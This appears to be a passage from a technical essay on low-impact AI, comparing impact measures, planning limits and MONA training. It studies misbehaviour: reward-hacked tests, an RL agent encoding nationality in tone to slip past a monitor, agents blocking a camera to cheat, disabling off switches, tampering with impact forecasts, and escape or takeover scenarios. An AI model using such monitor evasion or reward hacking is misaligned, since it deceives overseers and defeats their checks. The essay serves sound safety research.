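Suppose a yes-or-no outcome depends on whether the agent's push plus a random disturbance is above or below zero. The disturbance follows a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, and the agent cannot measure it. If the agent makes a push of size d toward the outcome it wants, its chance of getting that outcome is Φ(d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

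| Size of the push compared with the disturbance (d/σ) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 50.4% |

Waiting for chaos to enlarge the push doesn't improve these odds, because the disturbance grows by the same factor. So a strict enough size limit does bound steering by a single push. This covers most of the unavoidable physical side effects of acting, such as the movement of electrons inside the agent's processor.

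Repetition weakens this protection. If an agent makes n pushes in the same direction, each with its own independent disturbance, the pushes add up faster than the disturbances, and the ratio d/σ in the formula becomes √n · d/σ. If each push is one hundredth the size of the disturbance, the chance of success rises from 50.4 percent with one push to 84 percent with 10,000. Designers would have to limit the number of pushes as well as their size, and correct any slow drift before it built up.

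Digital equipment removes the protection almost entirely. Engineers design computers and networks so that noise does not change a message. Each device restores a weak signal to full strength before passing it on, and error-correcting codes repair bits that arrive wrong. An agent can therefore send a command using less than a millionth of a joule and rely on the receiving machine to get it exactly. Language works similarly among people, who can still understand a request if they miss a few words or hear it in a noisy room.

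An action's size is therefore relevant to its danger in some cases. An agent that can't aim can do more damage with more energy, so a size limit restrains it. A size limit can also bound steering by an agent in a closed physical setting, provided that its pushes are smaller than disturbances it can't measure, it can't repeat them often enough for their effects to add up, and nothing within its reach reliably amplifies weak signals. A small laboratory robot with a weak motor and no network connection might meet these conditions.

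No limit on the force or energy of an agent's actions, however low, will usefully bound what the agent can steer if it can still send messages to people or computers.

A size limit may still be worth having alongside limits on planning. An agent with poor foresight can compensate by controlling more of its surroundings, as it did in the XOR model by holding most of the bits fixed. A planning limit alone does not prevent this, but a size limit makes it much harder.

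## Impact measures that count only some effects

The same puff of air can move a storm by accident or on purpose, so a limit on the size of an action can't distinguish the two. The main alternative to limiting planning is to keep the impact penalty but measure something better than physical change. The penalty might count changes in a chosen list of facts about the world, in the situations the agent can still bring about, or in how well the agent could pursue other goals. A useful measure should penalize the agent only slightly for moving a storm by accident but heavily for moving the same storm on purpose.

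A small example lets us compare the proposals. A storm is about to destroy one of an island's two harbours. If the agent does nothing, each harbour has a 50 percent chance of being hit. The agent can run the fans of a cooling system in the ordinary way, which changes the storm's path unpredictably, so its forecast stays at 50 percent for each harbour. Or it can time the fans so that the storm is certain to hit the south harbour. After choosing, the agent has no further influence on the storm.

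### Comparing forecasts

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent then compares two forecasts of these facts, one for the world in which it is switched on (X) and one for the world in which it is not (¬X):

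R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

V is a complete list of values for all the chosen facts, and the maximum is over all possible lists. Nobody has to measure the facts, because the agent only estimates their probabilities. The designers must leave out any fact that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. They can include the whole country's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to notice.

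The same formula can compare an action with doing nothing. If the only fact on the list is which harbour the storm hits, ordinary cooling leaves both probabilities at 0.5, so R is 0. Timing the fans raises one probability from 0.5 to 1, so R is 0.5. The philosophy paper *Causation Beyond Manipulation* supports scoring the accidental effect of ordinary cooling as 0. It argues that people misread the butterfly effect when they think it means that a flap of wings changes the probability of a storm. A flap can help cause a storm without changing its probability, in which case it adds nothing to R.

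Adding facts to the list makes the penalty in this formula easier to evade. Suppose the list also includes 100 unrelated facts, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. No complete list then has a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and R for the deliberate storm falls from 0.5 to about 4 × 10⁻³¹. Adding up the differences over all the lists and halving the total restores R to 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their formula, and a practical version would need a change of this kind.

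They also propose measuring impact by how hard it is to detect. An ideal observer reads a growing random sample of data about the future until it can tell, at odds of ten to one, whether the AI was switched on. The more data it needs, the lower the impact. Ordinary cooling leaves no detectable trace in which harbour the storm hits. A storm hitting the harbour the AI chose is only twice as likely with the AI on as with it off, so the observer would need to see four such storms in a row, which gives odds of 16 to 1. A single act of steering between two outcomes therefore counts as low impact, even if the outcome matters enormously.

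### Counting lost options

Another approach is to count what the agent can no longer bring about. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachability r(x, y) of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already in y, falls as the number of steps needed to reach y rises, and is 0 if the agent can never reach y.

The simplest penalty would be 1 − r(x, x′), where x is the current state, x′ is the state that would have followed from doing nothing, and r measures how reachable x′ is from x. Any irreversible action would incur the maximum penalty, so the agent would get the same penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. In a chaotic world, nobody can restore the exact weather that doing nothing would have produced, so every action would incur the maximum penalty.

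Relative reachability replaces this with the average loss over all N states y:

d(x; x′) = (1/N) Σ max(r(x′, y) − r(x, y), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the difference with a box that blocks an agent's way. The agent can push the box sideways or down into a corner. Either way, it can't restore the exact original arrangement because it ends up on the other side of the box, so the simple penalty is the same. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner, because the box gets stuck there and the agent can no longer reach any arrangement with the box elsewhere.

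For the storm, the states have to be coarse, such as "ships are loading at the north harbour" and "ships are loading at the south harbour". Suppose each state has a reachability of 1 if its harbour survives and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over the agent's forecast, both reachabilities are 0.5 if the agent does nothing or runs the fans normally. Timing the fans changes them to 1 and 0. Only losses count, so the penalty is the loss of 0.5 averaged over the two states, or 0.25.

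### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with making anything the machine could make. If designers have given the agent a slightly wrong goal, they would like it to remain able to pursue the right one after they correct it. They can't list the right goal in advance, but an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many other goals may preserve that one too. This method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP), and its formula is

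R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, ∅ is the null action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect from an auxiliary goal, i, if it took the given action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent doesn't actually pursue the auxiliary goals. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

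In the harbour example, suppose the two auxiliary goals are loading ships at the north harbour and at the south harbour. Each is worth 10 if its harbour survives and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose also that timing the fans cools the building slightly better.

| | Do nothing | Ordinary cooling | Timed cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, north harbour goal | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Expected value, south harbour goal | 5 | 5 | 0 |
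| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Change divided by the scale of 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Final score with λ = 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |

Without the penalty the agent would time the fans, and with it the agent cools the building in the ordinary way.

AUP counts gains in an agent's ability as well as losses so that it penalizes the agent for disabling its off switch. If the agent expects people to switch it off, disabling the switch increases what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

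All three measures can therefore tell the accident from the deliberate act, but only if they compare forecasts, as the measure of control did in the XOR model. If they instead compare the possible outcomes one by one and average the differences, they measure sensitivity. Sensitivity is the same for both storms, because ordinary and timed cooling each have a 50% chance of changing which harbour the storm hits.

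| Measure | Accident, comparing forecasts | Deliberate, comparing forecasts | Accident, comparing outcomes | Deliberate, comparing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen facts | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AUP | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AUP compares forecasts, since Q is already an average, and so does Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. Krakovna and colleagues' formula compares one state with another. Naiff and Goel's example of a penalty on chosen facts averages the differences, so it would treat the two storms alike. These differences between formulas don't matter in a simulation without chance, where each action has one known result.

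### Tests in small worlds and larger ones

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are small maps where the agent moves one square at a time or waits. Each map had one possible side effect: pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back to break, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. An ordinary learning agent caused three of the five side effects. An AUP agent with 30 random auxiliary goals avoided them all, and in other runs five random goals were enough.

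Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it penalizes only lost options, and avoiding shutdown doesn't lose any. It failed the vase test because of its baseline. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass both tests with the same design choices as AUP, so the comparison between the two measures is mostly evidence about those choices.

The successful AUP agent also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that compared only the next step failed the off-switch test. The agent could wait one step and still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately seemed to change very little. At the discount rate used in the tests, the penalty was 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250.

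Steering a chaotic system depends on this kind of delay. In the simulation of Hurricane Sandy, most of the storm's displacement came in the last two of the seven days, so a penalty covering only the first five days would have counted a tenth of it. Krakovna and colleagues count effects at every later step but give distant ones less weight. If the weight falls by 1 percent per step, a permanent change that begins 500 steps later counts 0.7 percent as much as one that begins immediately. An agent that discounts the future less steeply than the penalty does has a reason to prefer slow methods.

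*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to environments more complex than these toy worlds. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with a modest drop in performance. It is surprising that one random goal was enough, and this suggests that abilities overlap a good deal in such simulated worlds.

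A later paper, *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022), explains why preserving options could be rational. The agent starts with only a probability distribution over its true goal, and at each step it has a probability p of learning it. Until then, it does best by weighing the average reward against its ability to pursue the range of possible goals, with a weight of p/(1 − p) on that ability. If p is 10 percent, the weight is about 0.11, and if p is 50 percent, it is 1. This gives designers some basis for setting the size of the penalty. However, the formula rewards the agent for gaining abilities, while AUP penalizes it for doing so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximizes its own power might prevent people from correcting it. The theory therefore supports keeping options open but not AUP's penalty for gaining power.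 They tested the theory in two gridworlds because their larger environment was too big to solve exactly.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) later applied the idea to language models, replacing AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers. It reports that the method restrained a misaligned coding agent and reduced ethical violations in text games. The method adjusts the penalty after observing whether each action did harm, which would be difficult if the harm took weeks to appear. None of these experiments compared an accident with a deliberate act that had the same result, so they don't test the storm problem.

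### Krakovna's dilemma

In 2019 Krakovna described a dilemma that chaos creates for impact measures. If a measure counts unpredictable effects, no action has a low impact, but if it exempts them, a capable agent can exert its influence through them.

A general exemption for the weather would certainly let the agent steer a storm without penalty. A narrower exemption, for whatever the agent itself can't foresee, appears to prevent this, since the agent foresees any effect it causes on purpose. Suppose the agent gains v if the storm hits the south harbour, and it forecasts that an action would change the probability of this by Δ. The same forecast then determines both its expected gain, vΔ, and its penalty, μ|Δ|. If μ is larger than v, steering the storm is never worthwhile, however good the forecast is.

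A penalty large enough to outweigh every gain would also outweigh the gain from the task, so the designers have to exempt the effect they want. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the stock outperforms all the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. Without the AI, they would have picked a stock at random and made the same announcement with a probability of 1/1,000. The penalty compares only worlds in which the announcement happens, so the AI can pick the winner without penalty but is penalized if anything else differs from how it would be after a lucky guess. This allows it about 10 bits of optimization power over the choice of stock and, if the measure works, very little over anything else. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of a result that people might have achieved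 without it.

They also consider exempting the AI's message instead of the announcement. This lets the AI answer any question, but they point out that the message itself can still be very dangerous.

The argument against steering also assumes that the same forecast guides both the agent's choices and its penalty. But the delayed-feedback device controlled a chaotic system without forecasting anything. Similarly, an agent might learn by trial and error to start its fans at moments that send storms where it benefits, while the model that calculates its penalty contains no link between fans and storms. The agent would then influence storms systematically without being penalized for it.

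An agent could also tamper with the forecast. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if the designers define the penalty as the output of a particular box, the agent can modify the box. Naiff and Goel argue that an agent has a strong incentive to change its world model until the model shows a low impact, regardless of what happens in the real world. They found very little research on this problem.

### Poison and the value of not knowing

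Exempting unforeseen effects might seem to reward ignorance. For example, it might let an agent release poison as long as the agent didn't know whom the poison would kill.

Whether an impact measure heavily penalizes harm to unknown victims depends on what it counts. Suppose an agent's poison will kill about 100 people in a city of a million, and the agent has no idea which ones. Each person's risk of death rises by only 0.0001. If the penalty depends on the largest change in any one person's risk, it is negligible. If the measure also counts total deaths, the agent foresees a near-certain change in that total, and the penalty is close to its maximum.

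A more serious case is an agent that doesn't know whether the substance is poisonous. Suppose it thinks the chance is 1 percent. If it releases the substance untested, its expected penalty is 1 percent of the full penalty. If it tests first and releases the substance whatever the result, it has a 1 percent chance of receiving the full penalty and otherwise receives none, so the average is the same. The average is lower if the agent withholds the substance when the test finds poison. The agent therefore can't reduce its expected penalty by staying ignorant, provided that it estimates the probabilities honestly. However, an agent that has never considered the possibility of poison still receives no penalty.

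In the storm example, the agent does benefit from not studying the weather. While it can't predict how its fans will affect the weather, ordinary cooling incurs no penalty. Now suppose it learns exactly how the air will respond. Half the time, it finds that ordinary cooling would move the storm from one harbour to the other. Cooling would then change which harbour is certain to be hit, so the penalty on chosen facts is at its maximum of 1. The average penalty for ordinary cooling therefore rises from 0 to 0.5.

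Poison only raises the death toll, while the fans save one harbour and destroy the other. Effects like those of the fans cancel out in the agent's forecast until it learns their direction. An agent that could predict the weather perfectly would be penalised for nearly everything it did, which is the first half of Krakovna's dilemma. The exemption works best for an agent with limited foresight, so it may depend on the same restriction that a planning limit would impose.

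### Cancelling side effects

The vase test shows how an impact penalty can give an agent a reason to undo its own good work. A vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, which earns the agent a reward. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, the vase counts as an impact for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, a patient is cured of cancer but still dies when the cancer would have killed them.

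Turner and colleagues avoid this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has no impact to cancel. Krakovna and colleagues use a variant of this baseline in their gridworlds, where relative reachability and AUP both avoided the bad incentives tested.

The stepwise baseline also has problems. In an example from Naiff and Goel, a self-driving car entering a bend will crash if it does nothing. The measure therefore compares its actions with a crash, and steering safely round the bend counts as a large impact. Naiff and Goel also point out that cancelling an effect is sometimes useful, as when a robot closes the door it opened to fetch the groceries.

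Yudkowsky's larger worry is an agent powerful enough to cancel its effects on the whole world. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could set all their chosen facts to any values. They intend the measure to stop an AI before it becomes that powerful, and have no defence against one that already is.

AUP handles this problem better, because the power to cancel side effects is also the power to do many other things. An agent that built a weather-control system would become much better at pursuing auxiliary goals that depend on the weather, and AUP would penalize that increase in ability. The forum post *Towards a New Impact Measure* presented an early version of AUP as a "closed-form solution to low impact". It claimed major progress against three drives that many researchers expect in advanced AI: self-improvement, self-protection and resource acquisition.

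Naiff and Goel describe how an agent can evade AUP. The penalty measures the agent's own abilities, so the agent can build a second machine that it doesn't control, or persuade a person to act for it. The agent's abilities may hardly change, while the machine or person gains the power that the penalty was supposed to discourage. A penalty on lost options is harder to evade this way, since a helper doesn't restore what the agent has lost. But it doesn't discourage the agent from gaining power, and an agent that could rebuild a harbour overnight would receive only a small penalty for destroying one. A penalty on changes to chosen facts about the world avoids the helper problem, because it applies regardless of who causes the change.

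### Whether impact depends on human values

Daniel Filan and Wei Dai, two critics of these proposals, doubt that anyone can measure impact without bringing in human values. The harbour example supports their doubt. AUP penalized the deliberate storm only because the auxiliary goals involved the harbours. If both goals had been about an observatory on a mountain, AUP would not have penalized destroying the south harbour.

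Naiff and Goel agree with the critics that a measure must specify what matters to people. They cite Armstrong's thought experiment about the planets' orbits, in which the death of humanity barely changes a measure of displaced mass. That requirement weakens the original case for low-impact agents, which was that "small change" might be easier to define than "harmless change".

They still think that impact is easier to learn than values. People who disagree about whether an invasion was right usually agree that it was a major event. Overestimating impact is also less dangerous than underestimating it, since it only makes the agent less useful. When people disagree about the size of an effect, designers could use the highest estimate, but that rule could become very restrictive. Naiff and Goel mention private blasphemy, which is grave to a believer and trivial to somebody who has lost their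 faith. With enough different people to satisfy, an agent might be able to do almost nothing.

Turner replies in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that discrete "effects" are the wrong thing to count. On his account, an event has a large impact on somebody if it greatly changes how well they can get what they want. Under this definition, nobody has to decide whether displaced air or displaced planets should count. The success of random auxiliary goals is his best evidence that designers can use this idea without first describing human values.

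That evidence comes from simulated worlds in which most goals need the same few things, such as room to move. An agent in a data centre and the people of an island share fewer needs, so a storm could destroy the islanders' homes and leave the agent able to do almost everything it could do before. Designers could add the islanders' goals to the auxiliary set, but they would then have to decide whose goals to include and how much weight to give each.

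## Limits on foresight

In the harbour example, the agent avoided a penalty for ordinary cooling only because it couldn't foresee how its fans would affect the storm. Designers could try to keep the agent from foreseeing such effects by weakening its world model, which would leave it unable to aim a distant storm. They could also shorten its planning horizon, so that it has no reason to aim one because distant effects don't count when it chooses.

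### Weakening the world model

Krakovna described the dilemma that chaos creates for impact measures and suggested restricting what an agent can predict about its own effects. This makes the agent less useful, since it also needs predictions to do its task. The designers have to decide which predictions to remove.

An agent that cools a data centre must predict how its fans will change the building's temperature over the next few hours. It also works better with a weather forecast, because it can cool the building before a hot afternoon. It never needs to know how the air leaving its fans affects the weather. Its designers could therefore keep the forecast and remove only the fans' effect on the weather from the agent's model, so that the agent expects the same weather whatever it does.

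Designers can easily leave a causal link out of a model with a hundred hand-picked variables, but this is hard in a model that has learned physics. An agent with such a model can infer the link between fans and storms from how fans move air and how moving air affects storms. To prevent this, the designers would have to remove the information that supports the inference, such as fluid dynamics or detailed wind readings.

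Coarser readings protect well against a single, early push. To shift a system by D and land within r of a target, an agent that pushes by d needs a forecast error below d·r/D. If its readings have an error of ε, the smallest push it can aim is

d_min = ε·D/r

Suppose the designers round an agent's readings of the Lorenz system so that the error is 0.001, and the agent wants to shift the system by 10 units and land within 1 unit of its target. The agent can't aim any push smaller than 0.01, so a size limit just below 0.01 would block every push it can aim. This protection fails if the agent finds better readings elsewhere or can keep measuring and correcting. Correcting once per time unit takes pushes of only about 0.0025.

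An agent with poor information can influence people much more easily than the weather. Hiding one random bit removes all of an agent's control over the hurricane in the XOR model, but an agent that knew nothing about the 1,000 coin-toss voters could still help Alice win. It needs only a rough idea of how people respond to flattery, threats or money, and designers can hardly remove that from an assistant that answers customers' emails. Weakening an agent's world model therefore reduces the danger most for the weather, where prediction is already hardest, and least for manipulation.

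An agent can't avoid harm it can't foresee. Suppose the cooling plant can either recycle its used coolant or drain it into the harbour, and draining is slightly cheaper. An agent that can't predict anything outside the building will drain it every time. An impact penalty calculated with the same model won't stop it, because the model predicts no impact from draining.

Harm can build up even when the harmful options have no advantage. If one in every 1,000 of the agent's choices causes serious damage outside, an agent that can't tell which choices are harmful has a 63 percent chance of causing such damage at least once in 1,000 choices. Weakening the model replaces deliberate harm with accidental harm, which makes sense only where accidents are minor or somebody else is watching for them.

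### Christiano's one-hour box

Designers can shorten an agent's planning horizon without reducing its knowledge. Christiano described a design with a short horizon in the 2012 discussion of the sneeze and the hurricane. His AI sits in a well-insulated box, and a random quantum event decides whether its actions have any effect. The penalty compares the outside world in those two cases over the next hour only. After thirty minutes, the operators destroy everything in the box except a register, a small piece of memory that holds the AI's answer. They read it once the hour is over.

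The penalty does not count the answer's later effects, which may be enormous. An oracle that foresees a new energy technology therefore has no reason to prevent it.

Yudkowsky asked whether the impact penalty made any difference. As far as he could tell, the proposal reduced to three simpler measures: give the AI a goal that ignores everything after the next hour, limit its output to a certain number of bits, and blow up the computer afterward. He asked for a case where those measures would fail and the full proposal would succeed.

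Christiano's example was an AI told to maximize the chance of receiving a reward signal within the hour. It might break out of the box and kill everyone to secure the signal. The penalty discourages this, but the three simpler measures don't, because everything the AI cares about happens before the hour is up. Christiano called the penalty a way of formalizing "stay in the box", and said he had argued at such length only to show that butterfly effects are not an obstacle to it.

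Each of them was right about a different kind of danger. A one-hour goal removes the motive for steering next month's storm, with or without an impact penalty, but it doesn't prevent fast damage. Another user in the thread gave a milder example, in which the AI hacks a few supercomputers to get more processing done before its time runs out. A horizon limit therefore needs to be combined with a safeguard that works within the horizon, such as thick walls, a size limit or an impact penalty.

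The AI's goal must also end no later than the penalty does. Otherwise, the AI gains by delaying its effects until the penalty no longer covers them. Christiano imagined it sending out helpers that wait for an hour and then take over the world, though he thought this would be hard to do without a predictable effect during that hour. He was more worried that the AI might choose a harmful answer, and he doubted that anyone could prevent this.

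Whether the AI has a motive to do that depends on how the operators score the answer. If the score depends on how people react after reading it, the AI's goal extends past the hour to include those reactions. An automatic checker inside the box avoids this for some questions, such as factoring a large number, where it can multiply the factors and compare the result with the original number. No such test exists for a business plan, so somebody has to judge in advance what the plan would lead to.

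### Training an agent one step at a time

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method from Google DeepMind, relies on an overseer for foresight. The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, but part of that reward is the overseer's opinion of how the step will affect the future.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare this with ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. Ordinary RL trains an agent to choose the action at step t that maximizes

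rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward at the end of a task can therefore strengthen a choice made at the beginning. MONA replaces the whole sum with

Iₜ + Aₜ

where Iₜ is the immediate reward and Aₜ is the overseer's approval.

Suppose a company uses ordinary RL to train the data-centre agent to save money over a year. If some fan schedules bring cooler weather a month later, the resulting savings will reinforce the choice of those schedules. Under MONA, later savings never reinforce an earlier choice. The overseer sees two ordinary schedules and has no reason to prefer one, so training doesn't teach the agent to steer the weather, even if the agent knows how.

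Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to stop multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a plan of two or more steps that its designers wouldn't want. They tested it in three settings. In each, they compared two agents that received the same rewards, and the training differed only in how far ahead it counted those rewards.

In the programming test, a language model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model scored the tests for correctness but was not instructed to check whether they covered the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

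The loan test measured whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent summarized a loan application, then decided whether to accept it using only the summary. The monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

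The ordinary RL agent scored higher than that and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one example, it wrote that a Welsh teacher's debts were very low compared with her income, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little money left over. When Farquhar and colleagues switched the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to the 0.4 limit with or without the switch.

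One experiment on longer plans used a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns a reward of 1, but a camera ends the game as soon as it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, and the agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. With good approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When blocking it took two or three boxes instead of one, the horizon could be longer before cheating appeared. The safe horizon therefore depends on how complicated the cheating is, which designers would rarely know in advance.

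These results are good evidence that the planning horizon itself can matter, because the agents had the same rewards and started with the same abilities. But the language-model tests had only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues had to tell the programming model that it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. Another test, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary RL never settled into the collusion the researchers expected.

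### How the overseer's foresight gets back in

MONA works only if the overseer judges how good a step seems, without using what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by changing the loan test so that approval depended on the decision a frozen model, one that no longer learned, made after reading each summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the profitable decision, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

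Better forecasts can do the same damage more gradually. An overseer might ask a prediction market how well each step will turn out. Traders who notice the hidden nationality would expect the agent to earn a high reward, and their bets would raise the approval without the overseer knowing why. In the storm example, an overseer might approve a fan schedule because an excellent weather model predicts a cheap summer. The agent would then learn to steer storms while looking only one step ahead, since the overseer has done the planning.

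The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised a related objection in 2020, which Filan (2025) put to David Lindner, one of MONA's designers. An overseer who approves of an action has usually imagined where it leads. The agent can therefore earn approval by choosing actions that make the overseer imagine a good future, even if the overseer is mistaken. Ngo's example is an AI that writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer approves because they expect the book to sell well, without realizing that it will be propaganda for AI.

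Ngo's objection applies most strongly to an agent that understands its overseer well. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the training incentive to control later states and rewards, but they accept that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's current approval. They think this is progress because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to cheat than a long plan does, and is easier for people to check.

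In the programming test, some agents cheated within a single step by writing code that recognized each test case and printed the expected answer. A penalty on long programs discouraged this, but MONA did not.

Filan also asked why the MONA agent had written good tests. If the overseer rewards only correctness, an easy test earns as much as a thorough one. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones somewhat higher scores, despite its instructions, and that the team hadn't tried scoring correctness alone. The short horizon removed the agent's reason to write easy tests, but its reason to write thorough ones probably came from how the overseer scored them.

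*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later replaced the perfect approval in the box-pushing game with approval from a less knowledgeable overseer, made up of two simple models. One model estimated the chance that the agent was doing the task as intended, and the other estimated the chance that it was cheating. The reward was the difference between the two estimates.

| | Ordinary RL | MONA with perfect approval | MONA with learned approval |
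|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary RL and perfect approval come from data that the original researchers released, so they aren't an independent replication. The learned-approval figures come from the best of several small trials, most of which Heath ran only once. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result shows that poor approval can make a short-sighted agent useless, but not whether the agent would stay honest as it became competent.

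A short training horizon also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. An early step that makes cheating possible may look good for other reasons, and the agent then has to plan only the remaining steps. In *MONA*, a forum post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that an agent might think about its own goals within a single step and choose an action that commits its later selves to them. Training wouldn't reward this, but agents that are good at their work might do it anyway. Designers would need some way to detect planning that arises despite the training.

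### Capping the push and the horizon together

A size limit fails against a patient agent, because chaos enlarges even a tiny push if the agent can wait. A horizon limit fails against a strong one, because a hard enough push does its damage immediately. Each limit covers the other's weakness. If the agent can push a chaotic system by at most d, and only effects within a time H count in its choices, the largest displacement it can count is about

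D_max = d·e^(λH)

The push may keep growing after H, but the agent has no incentive to control where it leads, so any later damage is accidental. The table applies the formula to the Lorenz system, where λ is about 0.906.

| Largest push allowed | Horizon of 1 | Horizon of 5 | Horizon of 10 | Horizon of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.93 | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| 0.00001 | 0.000025 | 0.00093 | 0.086 | 8.0 |
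| 0.00000001 | 0.000000025 | 0.00000093 | 0.000086 | 0.0080 |

Designers who want to keep the counted displacement below some value Δ can calculate the longest horizon they can allow:

H = ln(Δ/d) / λ

With Δ set at 1 unit, a limit of 0.01 on each push allows a horizon of about 5.1 time units, and a limit a thousand times stricter allows about 12.7. The designers can therefore give the agent useful foresight if they keep its pushes very small. They don't have to measure how well it predicts, because the bound holds even for an agent that knows the system perfectly.

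Repeated pushes weaken the bound by a fixed factor. If the agent pushes once every τ time units, always in the most effective direction, the displacements add up to less than

d·e^(λH) / (1 − e^(−λτ))

One push per time unit raises the limit by about 68 percent, and ten pushes per time unit raise it by a factor of about 11.5. The designers can correct for this by limiting the total push per time unit.

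However, the bound covers only one planning window, and an agent can steer through many windows in a row. Liu and colleagues' controller kept the Lorenz system on one wing by pursuing the same goal in every window, although chaos enlarges a push by less than 10 percent on average over the controller's ten-step window. To prevent such steering, designers would also have to restrict the goals the agent pursues from one window to the next.

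The formula also leaves out amplifiers other than chaos. Pressing the button that cuts off electricity to a million houses prevents, within a second, the delivery of about 300 billion times the energy used to press it. In Lorenz's weather model, where differences double every four days, a disturbance would take about five months to grow that much. A one-hour horizon is extremely short for the weather, but long enough for an agent on a computer network to send thousands of messages, move money or copy itself to another machine.

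People can also read a message, believe it and start acting on it within minutes, and they may continue long after the agent's horizon has passed. The combined limit is therefore strongest for a machine that affects only air, water or other physical systems with a known growth rate. If an agent can reach people or computers, its designers would have to control what it can send as well as the force of its actions.

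MONA has a similar problem with the size of a step. Its horizon is a number of steps rather than a length of time, and a single step could start a program that runs for weeks. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping steps safely smaller than the smallest step that could do unacceptable harm. They admit that nobody knows how small that is for an agent far more capable than people.

### Long tasks and long plans

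Developers are working towards agents that can complete longer tasks, which might seem to rule out a short planning horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the best-known measure of this progress. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

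Despite its name, METR's time horizon is a poor measure of how far ahead a model plans. METR describes it as a measure of task difficulty, not of how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a one-hour limit on running time may permit work that would take a person most of a day.

An agent could complete a 16-hour task by choosing one good step after another. METR's typical long task is repairing a complicated program in which each fix exposes a new fault. The agent has to remember what it has already tried, which takes memory more than foresight. Conversely, an agent could write a single email in seconds and choose every word for its effect on an election two years later. METR would count that as a short task, although the agent planned two years ahead.

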